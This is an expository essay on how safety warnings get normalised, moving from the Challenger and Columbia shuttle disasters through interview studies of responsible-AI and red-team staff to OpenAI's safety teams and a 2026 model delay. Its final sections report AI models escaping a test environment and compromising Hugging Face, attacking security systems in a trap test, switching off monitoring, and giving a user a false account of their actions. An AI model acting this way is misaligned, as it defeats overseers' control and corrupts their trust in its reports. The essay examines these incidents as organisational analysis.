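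Thiokol had calculated that a ring could lose at most 0.090 inch, and a ring with 0.095 inch cut away had still sealed in the laboratory, a margin of about 5%. The nozzle ring of April 1985 lost nearly twice the supposed maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, concluded that this ring had been faulty from the start and that a stronger leak test would catch the next one. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested to him that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle, he should also have doubted it for the field joints.

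In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his vice president that a seal failure in a field joint could kill a crew. Thiokol set up a task force, but its members complained that colleagues were obstructing it, and one manager began a progress report with the word "HELP!" In August, Thiokol and Marshall had told NASA headquarters that the seals needed fixing at an "accelerated pace" and that it was safe to keep flying meanwhile.

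### The night before the launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers in Utah held a telephone conference with NASA managers in Alabama and Florida, which the Rogers Commission later reconstructed from testimony. The forecast for the next morning's launch was about 26°F. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching if the O-rings were colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. Boisjoly explained that cold rubber is stiff, so sealing the joint would be like pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. In Thiokol's tests, a ring at 100°F had stayed in contact with the metal as the gap widened, while one at 50°F had not regained contact after ten minutes.

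Someone on the call objected that the October flight, at 75°F, had also had soot behind its rings. Boisjoly answered that the soot from the cold flight had been much worse, but he could not put a number on his concern when asked. George Hardy, the deputy director of science and engineering at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, though he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy argued that the data did not change the reasons for accepting the joint. By his own account, he may also have said that a 53°F limit could delay the launch until April.

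Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson repeated their objections until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, said that this had to be a management decision and asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers then agreed to recommend the launch. Lund later told the commission that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly. That night its staff were instead trying to prove that the motor would fail, and they could not.

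The participants had also made the mistake of considering only flights with damaged rings, whose temperatures ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. If they had included the undamaged flights, they would have seen damage to field joints on all four flights at 63°F or below and on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. Temperature mattered even after accounting for NASA's strengthened leak test, which was in use on all four cold flights. By the commission's table, it was also in use on eleven of the warm flights, and only two of those had damaged field joints.

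The objections never reached the officials who could have stopped the countdown. Information was supposed to pass from the contractor to Marshall, then to the shuttle programme's managers at the Johnson Space Center in Houston, and finally to headquarters. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, decided not to pass the objections on. Around midnight he and Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the programme manager, about the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died.

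### How a warning sign becomes normal

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that managers had mostly followed the rules, though she had begun studying the launch as a case of rule-breaking under pressure. She described a "normalisation of deviance", in which people gradually accept a warning sign as normal because nothing bad has yet followed from it.

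Engineers came to accept O-ring damage in steps. The designers had expected no hot gas to touch the rings, so the first burn showed that something was wrong. Engineers investigated, worked out how much rubber a ring could lose and still seal, and formally accepted damage up to that limit. The shuttle flew and landed safely. When similar damage appeared again, it was within their experience and needed less explanation. When worse damage appeared, they repeated the process and set a higher limit. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared this to Russian roulette, in which each player who survives thinks the next shot is safer. Vaughan argued that each step had involved real engineering work and looked reasonable to people who had accepted the one before.

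Aldrich, a more senior manager, told the commission that the booster managers no longer classed erosion as an anomaly, so nobody entered it in the log that would have alerted his office.

The rival explanation is that managers knew the danger and took the risk anyway to protect the schedule or the contract. Sociologists call such people amoral calculators. Some evidence supports this, including the commission's conclusion that Thiokol's managers had reversed their advice at Marshall's urging "to accommodate a major customer". But Mulloy had imposed the launch constraint, which a man hiding a known danger would be unlikely to do. Even Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable with flights at temperatures the shuttle had already experienced. The managers also had more reason to fear an explosion than a delay, though this matters only if they thought an explosion was likely.

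Vaughan's account is weaker on why Marshall did not tell Houston. Mulloy's defence was that no launch criterion covered the temperature of the joints, so the matter was Marshall's to settle. But another rule required Marshall to report launch constraints to Houston, and it had not reported the one on the joints. The commission noticed that Marshall tended to keep serious problems to itself. Loyalty to the centre probably explains this better than habituation to risk.

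The remedy depends on which explanation is right. NASA could replace the managers if their calculation caused the Challenger accident, but if the cause lay in how the organisation judged risk, their successors would make the same mistake with a different part, as they did with Columbia.

### The "silent" safety programme

NASA employed safety staff to catch such trends. The Rogers Commission called their work "the silent safety program" because no witness had mentioned them in many hours of testimony. Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the conference the day before the launch.

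At Marshall, the director of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw development of the shuttle hardware. Hardy, who was appalled by Thiokol's advice, was that director's deputy. A safety engineer who took Thiokol's side would therefore have had to contradict one of the most senior people in his chain of command. At the Kennedy Space Center, most of the safety offices reported to the supervisors responsible for preparing the shuttle for launch. These staff depended for their posts and resources on the managers whose work they checked. In Washington, the chief engineer was responsible for safety overall and had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on shuttle safety and reliability, and another spent a tenth.

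NASA declared the shuttle "operational" after four test flights, and managers thought routine flying would need less checking. Marshall's safety workforce shrank as flights increased. A panel on crew safety, which had met 24 times between 1974 and 1978, ceased to exist in a merger when its chairman retired in 1981.

The safety staff also weakened their own position. In 1983 the safety director at Johnson proposed a change that ended Marshall's duty to report most safety problems and trends to Houston. He later said he wanted to streamline the system. Five weeks after the Challenger accident, Marshall's problem reports still listed the field joint as having a backup. Marshall's safety director, Wiley Bunn, admitted that his office had the O-ring data and that, when properly assembled, the data "just jumps off the page".

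### What the first reform changed

The disaster made large changes possible, as crises did in Crozier's French offices. Thiokol and NASA redesigned the joint, and the shuttle did not fly again until September 1988. The commission had asked for a safety office with direct authority throughout the agency, independent of the programmes it checked. NASA created one under a new associate administrator, George Rodney, who came from the aerospace company Martin Marietta and reported directly to the head of the agency.

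The new office never had the control over safety staff that the commission had wanted. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which examined the second loss, the people who checked the shuttle still worked at the centres and depended on the shuttle programme for their resources. Cuts in the 1990s reduced the programme's purchasing power by about 40% over a decade. In 1996 NASA gave most of the shuttle's daily operations to one contractor and moved the programme's management from headquarters back to Houston, reversing a change it had made after Challenger. The safety office kept its title and its place at headquarters while the staff, money and inspections beneath it shrank, which is close to what Meyer and Rowan meant by decoupling.

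### The pictures nobody took

Columbia's fault was in the insulating foam covering the shuttle's large fuel tank. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision Making at NASA* (2003), the original design rules forbade the tank to shed debris, because parts of the shuttle's heat protection were so soft that a light press of a thumbnail left a mark. Foam came off on flight after flight anyway, but the shuttles returned, and managers came to see the damage as something to repair between missions. When a large piece hit one of the boosters in October 2002, managers declined to class this as an anomaly and let the deadline for analysing it slip until after Columbia's next launch.

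Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, and foam struck its left wing 82 seconds later. Analysts saw the impact on film the next day but could not tell how bad it was. Bob Page, who led the group studying the launch photographs, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy, whether the military could photograph the wing in orbit. According to a NASA case study (2013), the agency had formal procedures for this but had rarely used them. Hale had the necessary security clearance and passed the request on. Engineers in Houston who were assessing the damage also asked for pictures, through their own managers.

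Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, heard that somebody wanted images. According to The New York Times (2003), she spent much of 22 January trying to find out who. She asked in the room where engineers worked on problems during flights but learned nothing, although Rodney Rocha, a senior structural engineer who wanted the pictures, worked there. NASA then withdrew Hale's request to the Defense Department. Rocha wrote an email protesting the refusal but did not send it. After the accident, he said he regretted not speaking up at Ham's meeting.

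Spaceflight Now's *Ham overcome by emotion when describing anguish* (2003) reported Ham's statement that she had never received a formal request for images and had accepted a hurried analysis led by Boeing. Her account is compatible with the engineers' story, since they had asked people they knew instead of the officials named in the procedure, and Ham was looking for an official requirement. The board found that managers wanted proof that the images were needed, which the engineers could not provide without the images. The burden of proof had been reversed in much the same way on the eve of Challenger's launch. According to the aviation journalist Tim Furniss, the board's chairman, the retired admiral Harold Gehman, told Congress that bureaucracy had kept NASA from accepting an outside agency's offer to take pictures.

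Columbia broke apart on its return on 1 February, killing its crew of seven. Pictures of the damage might not have saved them, though the board judged that a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but feasible if managers had recognised the damage early enough.

### An independent technical authority

The board blamed NASA's culture as much as the foam, and concluded that the institutional causes of the Challenger accident "have not been fixed". Vaughan joined the board's staff and helped write its comparison of the two accidents, so its agreement with her theory does not independently confirm it. But the pattern in the foam record does not depend on her interpretation.

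The board's main organisational demand was an independent authority that would own the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every waiver. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Under this arrangement, Mulloy could not have waived his own launch constraint. The aviation journalist Graham Warwick reported that the board made 29 recommendations, 15 of which NASA had to carry out before flying again, but NASA needed only a detailed plan for the technical authority by then.

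NASA accepted all the board's findings and promised to comply. A critic published by SpaceRef thought NASA had agreed too quickly. NASA already kept a ranked list of hazards, and the critic argued that it should have compared the board's recommendations with that list before spending limited money on them. Outside investigators know most about the accident they investigated, and the next accident may have a different cause.

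In 2005 NASA made its chief engineer the independent technical authority, and engineers under him approved changes to particular systems. The next year it replaced this with a broader scheme that gave technical authority to engineers at each centre. These engineers were inside NASA but outside the programme, and reported through the centre's director instead of the programme manager.

On its first flight after the accident, the shuttle again shed a large piece of foam. An early test of the safety organisation came before the flight of July 2006, when the chief engineer and the head of safety both declined to approve the launch because of the remaining foam. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not appeal, because the crew could take shelter in the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. The flight went well. In 1986 the objection had stopped two levels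 below the top, whereas Griffin heard the 2006 objection himself and took public responsibility for rejecting it, though the safety staff still could not stop him.

The shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without another loss, and NASA retired it in 2011. That is weak evidence that the reform worked, because the shuttle also made 87 successful flights between the two accidents.

### A panel that could only advise

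NASA also had a standing source of outside advice, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967. By law the panel reviewed the plans that NASA referred to it and advised the agency's head, but it could not delay a flight. Up to four of its nine members could come from NASA, and all its staff were NASA employees, so it depended on the agency for much of what it knew. The Rogers Commission valued the panel's work but found no sign that it had ever looked into the design of the booster joint.

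The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel gave NASA some good warnings. In 1985 it told the agency not to treat the shuttle as an operational vehicle, according to SlashGear's *The Columbia Disaster*. Another group of reviewers repeated the point in 1999, but NASA was still doing so in 2003. All the panel's members resigned that September after criticism that it had too little influence. Congress later required the new panel to report every year on whether NASA was complying with the Columbia board's recommendations. The reports go to Congress as well as NASA, so ignoring the panel has become more embarrassing, but its advice is still not binding.

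### Applying the idea to AI developers

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI developers are exposed to the same drift. Using Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, they identify four causes: pressure to produce, false reassurance from past success, organisational divisions that keep information from decision-makers, and weakened independent oversight. They see all four at the leading AI companies. Each release that passes without catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter tests of the next model, and the companies write and enforce most of their own safety rules. They recommend safety teams that can halt a release and that the managers responsible for shipping it cannot overrule.

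Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof. They chose cases that ended in disaster, which can show how drift works but not how often it leads to disaster. Researchers' resignations and companies' rule changes are consistent with drift, but also with organisations learning as they go. They propose testing which is happening by looking at what prompts the rule changes. Companies that are learning should change their rules when new evidence about safety appears, while companies that are drifting should loosen them when a competitor makes a move.

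The comparison between NASA and AI developers is weakest for the O-rings, because the evidence there was so clear. Thiokol's engineers could measure a burn in thousandths of an inch and compare it with a design that allowed none. AI developers often cannot tell whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning or normal for such systems, and they have no original specification to drift from. This could make drift harder to notice, and it makes drift harder for an outsider to show. AI companies also discuss such risks far more openly than NASA did before 1986, but openness may not be enough to prevent an accident. The O-ring story was well known at NASA by 2003, when it lost Columbia.

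## Responsible-AI staff in technology companies

Barkett and colleagues want AI companies to have safety teams that can halt a release. Interviews with people already doing similar work have found few with that power. Companies usually call this work "responsible AI". Its staff check whether a system treats groups of people fairly, protects their privacy, gives understandable reasons for its decisions and avoids other harm. The engineers and managers on the product team build the system and decide when to launch it, so responsible-AI staff have to persuade them to fix any problems.

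### Half a decade of research

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. In 106 of them, researchers interviewed staff, with an average of 27 participants per study. Other studies used surveys or workshops. Only two included a controlled experiment, and only three used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches people at work and questions them. Nine included participants from Asia.

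Deng and colleagues found progress. Until about 2022, developers who tested for unfair bias mostly did so after a public incident or because one of them cared about it, and some discovered bias by accident. In studies since 2023, more staff describe regular tests, written internal rules and specialised jobs. Comparisons between studies can mislead because their participants differ, but Vaast interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they saw a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

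More than 120 of the studies report that companies give responsible AI lower priority than building and launching products. Responsible-AI teams are still short of staff and often have to work within the product team's budget and timetable. It may also be unclear who is responsible for a task such as documenting a model's faults. This is even harder to settle when one company builds an application on another's model, because the application's developer holds the data on real users while the model's developer knows how the model was designed.

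Companies consult outsiders more than they used to, but they usually involve users only after the main features are finished. Some teams tried to bring in specialists but failed because they had too little money or time. Privacy rules kept developers of medical systems from showing their data to doctors. The contract workers who label training data have few ways to object to instructions they think are biased. A few companies have set up review boards, which could give outsiders a regular say, but the boards often lack clear authority.

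The figure of 120 measures how often researchers heard a complaint, not how many companies neglect the work, since several studies may have drawn on staff of the same few firms. Deng and colleagues are also partly insiders, as five of the nine work at Microsoft Research.

### Testing a finished product

Red teaming is an attempt to make a system fail, for example by coaxing a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions. The term comes from military exercises in which a "red team" attacks a "blue team". Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people, recruited in China, who did this or closely related work on systems that generate text, images or video. Most were employees or contractors of technology companies, but five were university researchers. More than half had less than a year's experience. The interviews lasted 46 minutes on average, and the three interviewers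 sorted the transcripts into recurring themes.

Eleven participants said that testing began after developers had built the software, when a serious finding is expensive to act on. One worked for a firm that other companies hired to attack their systems. His team got a weather service to report made-up disasters, and the managers at first thought the results might be useful for social media promotion. The team then broke into the system behind the service and paused its weather sensors. The defenders could not fix the flaw, and the furious managers ordered the attacks to stop. Another contractor said that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the blue team, the defenders, should win. These testers worked outside the product team, but they could not ignore what the people in charge wanted to hear, much like the auditor whose client pays her fee.

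The testers tended to be junior. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

One participant said that working closely with the developers made testers less creative, because once they knew how their colleagues had trained a model, they looked for faults along the same lines. A manager told an outside expert, by contrast, not to bother with attacks already described online. The manager assumed that the engineers had fixed them, though a tester might reasonably have wanted to check.

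Where a regulator set the standard, companies often aimed no higher. The same expert received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and monitoring firms, and tried to make a government chatbot repeat them. Such a test can miss any harm that does not involve a listed word. An engineer at an online shopping company said it would aim to be "the second least" compliant firm in AI safety, because regulators would notice only the worst. Some companies did more. At one developing an AI therapist, staff arranged for a human counsellor to step in when a test user showed serious distress.

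Chinese regulation and office hierarchies may explain some of this, but late testing also happens outside China. For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people in the United States who had worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. One of them joined a major project three months before its launch and received the message, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think."

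### Awareness without authority

Engineers in a recent British study noticed problems easily, unlike Merton's rule-bound officials. According to the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026), Alessia Vlasceanu held in-depth interviews with AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research organisations. The engineers pointed out inaccurate outputs, unfair automated decisions and systems that were hard to explain, and described safeguards they wanted to add. Deadlines, tick-box compliance and rewards for speed made it hard to act on these concerns, and raising them could harm the engineers' careers. Vlasceanu calls this "ethical awareness without ethical agency" and concludes that more training for individual engineers will not solve the problem.

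Deng and colleagues recommend more training because many staff misuse the tools. Some ran every fairness test in a software package without understanding what each one measured. Others tried to remove bias by deleting the data on people's sex, although other data can still reveal it. The two conclusions are compatible, since an engineer can recognise that a system is unfair without knowing how to measure or correct the problem. But training cannot give her the time or authority to act on what she learns. The Manchester announcement does not give the number of engineers who took part, and the researchers plan a larger survey to test their findings.

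Ali, Christin and colleagues described the same gap three years earlier in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023). They interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former responsible-AI staff, and called these staff "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had to win support one colleague at a time. Most colleagues were friendly, but a product team could agree with a criticism without acting on it.

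One reason was that companies judged teams by numbers such as revenue or monthly users, which do not rise when staff prevent a harm. An intern whom Ali and colleagues call James worked for a company that made money by keeping users engaged. His job was to find evidence that leaving its platform unrestricted would lose more money than restricting it. He never saw such evidence while he was there, so the product stayed as it was. The burden of proof lay on those who urged caution, as it had on Boisjoly on the eve of the Challenger launch. Deng and colleagues found that some companies now count documentation towards staff's performance targets, which rewards the effort but does not show what harm the staff prevented.

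Promotion depended on the same numbers, so anyone who delayed a launch could hurt colleagues' careers as well as their own. A man called Dave, who had started his company's work on AI ethics, left because he expected to discover a serious problem close to a launch and have to become a whistleblower without protection. Many participants thought the danger was greater for people from marginalised groups, and mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google was widely reported. Although Ali and colleagues recorded the risks people felt and did not count how often companies punished anyone, fear alone can stop people from speaking up.

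The staff lacked formal authority, so they depended on sympathetic managers, who often moved on. James had three bosses in three months. Several people in Ahlawat and colleagues' study lost their jobs before or after their interviews. One participant's company laid off a senior ethics employee and informally asked the participant to continue some of the work as a volunteer.

Donig's *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development* reports that roles such as AI ethicist and algorithmic auditor fell from 58% of "responsible tech" jobs in 2021 to 8% in 2025, while jobs in legal and regulatory compliance came to dominate. These are shares, so the number of ethicists may have fallen much less if the field grew. Even so, the figures suggest that companies increasingly hire people to meet legal requirements rather than to look for other problems with a product.

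### How staff changed products

Ahlawat and colleagues also found staff who succeeded, most often by pointing to the law. One participant said that if a single lawyer calls a change a legal requirement, "this will override any amount of executive disgruntlement". Some companies had created teams to document their models or make ad delivery fairer, because existing or expected laws required it. Crozier's account of power explains why this works. Executives worry about lawsuits and damage to the company's reputation, so staff who can reduce these uncertainties become harder to ignore. The law can have this effect before anyone enforces it. Deng and colleagues found that companies wrote policies and hired staff because they expected regulation.

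Staff also built their own reviews into product releases. The reviews were voluntary at first, and one participant described "banging on virtual doors" to get teams to take part. Later, with support from company leaders, they became compulsory alongside the existing privacy and security checks. Reviewers could require the most important changes before a launch and schedule others for later versions. Senior leaders sometimes read the review documents closely enough to question data that looked selective.

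Insiders changed a routine with the support of people who had authority over it, as in Feldman's housing department. The spread of compulsory reviews is probably the biggest change since Ali and colleagues' study, in which only a small minority of participants described them. But a formal review does not guarantee influence. The employee whose findings were not going to matter worked at a company with well-defined release procedures.

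Ali and colleagues' participants had their best experiences reviewing products that were still ideas, because the team could change direction without missing a deadline. Late in the process, they could still get compromises. Before the launch of one generative AI product, the ethics team wanted to block certain sensitive requests and answers. The product team refused to restrict a feature it saw as a selling point, but accepted the more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system.

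Staff had the most freedom in a crisis, such as a public scandal, or during a tense period such as an election, when companies wanted quick action and let them decide how to fix a model. This authority was temporary, as it was for the supervisors in Crozier's Clerical Agency during the busy season, but some of its results lasted. One engineer's emergency method for sorting sensitive content grew into a wider project. Haste also led to bad fixes. One company's list of blocked words, introduced before public demonstrations of its new products, broke other systems.

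Succeeding on these terms narrowed what staff could work on. A manager who worked on fairness said there was "virtually no way" to get a change made if it would clearly harm the product and leaving it out carried no legal risk. Others presented their proposals as quality improvements. One participant in Ali and colleagues' study rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams, because she thought everyone could support making a better product. This approach works less well for problems that affect few users.

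Not all the staff wanted more authority. Many in Ahlawat and colleagues' study saw their job as providing accurate information, and one thought it was right for product managers to make the final decision, since a model also has to be useful and affordable. A team responsible only for preventing harm may block a product whose benefits outweigh its risks. That is a reason to let someone else overrule the team, but it doesn't justify leaving the decision to managers whose targets depend on the launch.

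### Who agrees to be interviewed

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people for their 25 interviews. Many declined because they had signed non-disclosure agreements or because company lawyers advised against it, and four participants refused to be recorded. Ahlawat and colleagues found participants through LinkedIn, personal contacts and online groups on technology ethics. The interviews may make companies look worse than they are, because people with a grievance may be more willing to talk, or better, because the staff whom companies have silenced most effectively are missing. Ahlawat and colleagues also did not seek out legal and policy staff, although their participants considered lawyers especially powerful.

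The interviews mostly reflect the views of responsible-AI staff, many of whom admitted that they did not know how product teams reached their decisions. Ali and colleagues did speak to a director outside the field, who said he had never needed the fairness team and that ethical problems rarely arose at his company, which academics had publicly criticised several times for racial bias. The researchers also asked product managers they knew at large firms whether their companies had a responsible-AI team. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team.

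None of these interview studies measures how often product teams follow the advice they get. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody carried out, but it does not show what share of recommendations went unimplemented. Ahlawat and colleagues suggest a better measure, which is how often a company goes ahead with a product update that has failed a test for bias. This would show directly how far the company's policy is decoupled from its practice.

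Deng and colleagues reviewed studies that mostly concern older predictive systems, not the generative models behind today's chatbots. They urge researchers to study OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where the speed and stakes of the work may create problems that did not come up in the existing interviews.

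## Safety teams and researchers at OpenAI

OpenAI is one of the companies that Deng and colleagues want researchers to study. Since 2024 it has closed or reorganised several of its safety teams. In August 2026 it slowed work on its most capable model under its own safety rules. Two months later it dismissed three safety staff, including one who had been its contact with outside investigators. The evidence comes mostly from company posts, journalists and former employees, and much of it comes from people with an interest in defending their positions.

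### Four teams and their say over releases

The superalignment team worked on how to safely build AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, the same month that its leaders, co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, left the company. Leike said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Obsolete's 2025 newsletter article *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* adds that the team reportedly never got the computing power OpenAI had promised it. The team did research and did not decide on releases. Executives controlled its computing power, so they could weaken the team without overruling it.

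The Preparedness team was closer to the decision. It tested models for the severe dangers listed in OpenAI's safety framework, but executives decided what to do about the results. In July 2024 OpenAI moved the team's head, the MIT professor Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning without announcing the change. An anonymous former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry was at one point the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". If this one account is accurate, the power belonged more to Mądry than to his team, and OpenAI could end it by giving him another job.

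Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over from Mądry. By April 2025 he had left the post and described himself as an intern on a team that applied AI to healthcare. OpenAI then divided the preparedness work among several teams and put the Safety Advisory Group in charge of safety governance. Sandhini Agarwal chaired the group, whose leadership rotates every year. A company spokesperson said she decided which safeguards were necessary. But the group still had only an advisory role, and the framework OpenAI published that month did not name the group's members.

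Other senior safety staff had left by then. In October 2024 Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for very capable AI, resigned, and OpenAI broke up his team too. Five of OpenAI's technical and safety leaders, including Mądry, sat on the board's safety committee when it began work in May 2024. Less than a year later, only two of them still had similar jobs at the company. One former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so compartmentalised that staff could not tell what the company had promised or whether it had kept those promises.

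OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team in February 2026 (Ropek 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*). The company had said the team's purpose was to keep its systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values." It reassigned the members, and their leader became its "chief futurist." Under the framework, the team had no formal role in releases.

Around the same time, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from its competitor Anthropic to run preparedness, a post he held for about five months. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and that senior staff in other teams had taken over its subjects, such as biological and cyber risk. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this, saying that the team still existed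 and that the leaders for each subject all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web added the denial to its article and admitted that it should have asked for comment first. Both accounts have different people leading the work on different dangers, but they differ on whether a team still connects them.

The Next Web overstated the old team's power when it argued that a named team had "owned" the decision that a model was too dangerous, and that senior people inside the product teams now made it. The old team had always sent its results to others for a decision. One reason the article gave to welcome the change is that colleagues can file warnings with a central team and forget them. Specialists who work beside the engineers may get a quicker response, but they may also find it harder to contradict those engineers, as NASA's safety staff did.

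OpenAI's safety teams did not have the kind of power over the company that maintenance workers had in the tobacco factories Crozier studied. The company repeatedly reassigned the teams' work and kept releasing models.

### How the Astra delay began

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI immediately stopped some of its research systems from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for good results, on the models it was preparing for release. It held back its largest planned training run for longer.

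On 7 August OpenAI announced a second problem. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explained that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, a not-yet-released model that had played no part in the July incident. A model is at this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

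The company then paused all internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the first report of the delay, described the slower development as a requirement of the framework. Unlike NASA's managers before the Challenger launch, OpenAI treated uncertainty about the danger as enough reason to slow down.

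On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) added that automated monitors now examined a model's internal activity, its reasoning and its use of tools. Staff on call were expected to pause the work if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covered. A significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still on hold. OpenAI also said it would revise the framework under which it had just slowed the model.

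OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI confirmed that the model was at the Critical level but judged that its new safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. Its tests included a trap based on the July incident, in which a model working on a very hard task could attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried this in 56% of the tests when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never did. In another set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

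OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the problem. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations got it first, and that paying ChatGPT users and software developers were to follow within days. Only a small group of testers got its most advanced cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

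Six days after the release, OpenAI corrected its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain more clearly which tests it had built after training and how the trap related to the training and the July incident. It also added that a lack of observed failures did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* mentions that in October OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its models had switched off monitoring while carrying out a task. In one, Astra reportedly gave the user a false account of what it had done. The September results were therefore weaker evidence of Astra's behaviour in ordinary use than they first appeared.

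### Rules, incidents, staff and regulators

The July incident explains part of the delay. The two-week pause in training directly followed it and covered some of Astra's training as well as other models'. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI learned of the attack a week after it happened, which gave the company an obvious reason to improve its monitoring, whatever its framework required.

The framework explains another part. After the incident, OpenAI began to monitor all reinforcement learning and testing that involved tools, for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. When it concluded on 7 August that Astra might be at the Critical level, it extended the monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. The incident had already happened, so the finding about Astra must have prompted this step. The company had defined the threshold before it knew about Astra, and executives who wanted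 to ignore it would have had to explain why. Still, OpenAI might have taken the same precaution without a written framework.

Under the framework, OpenAI decided for itself when the risk was low enough to end the delay. It has not published a planned release date for Astra, so outsiders cannot tell how many weeks the release was delayed. The Next Web noted that OpenAI had also not said who made the August decision. It could have been the Safety Advisory Group, the subject leaders, or executives who acted before anyone advised them to.

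Staff may also have influenced the decision because OpenAI risked losing them. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* quoted Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, as arguing that more researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior people had recently left, including Agarwal and the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke. The threat of resignation gives power to people whose skills competitors want, but Freedman was judging from outside the company, and no departing employee is known to have made the pause a condition of staying.

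The safety staff were less successful when some of them warned that the company was losing the ability to read its models' reasoning, one of the best ways to catch a model misbehaving. Android Authority reported that Astra used a technique called opaque recurrence, which can make its written reasoning harder to follow, and that OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that monitoring was becoming more difficult. OpenAI released the model with extra monitoring instead of holding it back until its reasoning was easier to read. Warnings seem to have carried more weight when the framework already had a threshold for the danger.

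Expected regulation is the hardest cause to assess. Both OpenAI and Anthropic faced a voluntary federal review whose details were not public, and both were preparing to sell shares to the public, which could have made either company more cautious or more hurried. Anthropic announced in the same month that it did not need to pause if it followed its own safeguards. If the review or the share sale had been enough to cause a pause, Anthropic should probably have paused too. Its models had also got into outside systems during tests, but only because someone had mistakenly given them internet access, not because they had escaped. OpenAI's particular incident and threshold seem to explain the difference between the companies better than the pressures they shared, although a comparison of two companies cannot settle it.

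By Barkett and colleagues' test, OpenAI's decision to rewrite its framework looks like learning rather than drift, because it followed an accident and an alarming test result. The timing doesn't indicate whether the new rules will be stricter, and OpenAI has weakened its rules before. When OpenAI revised the framework in 2025, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out that the company had dropped a promise to test versions of its models given extra training in dangerous subjects.

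### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI asked METR to examine the July incident independently. METR employees Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another nonprofit, who was under contract to METR. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had only two days on the premises at first, and OpenAI later invited them back twice, for a total of six days. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* quotes their statement that they took no payment from OpenAI for the assessment.

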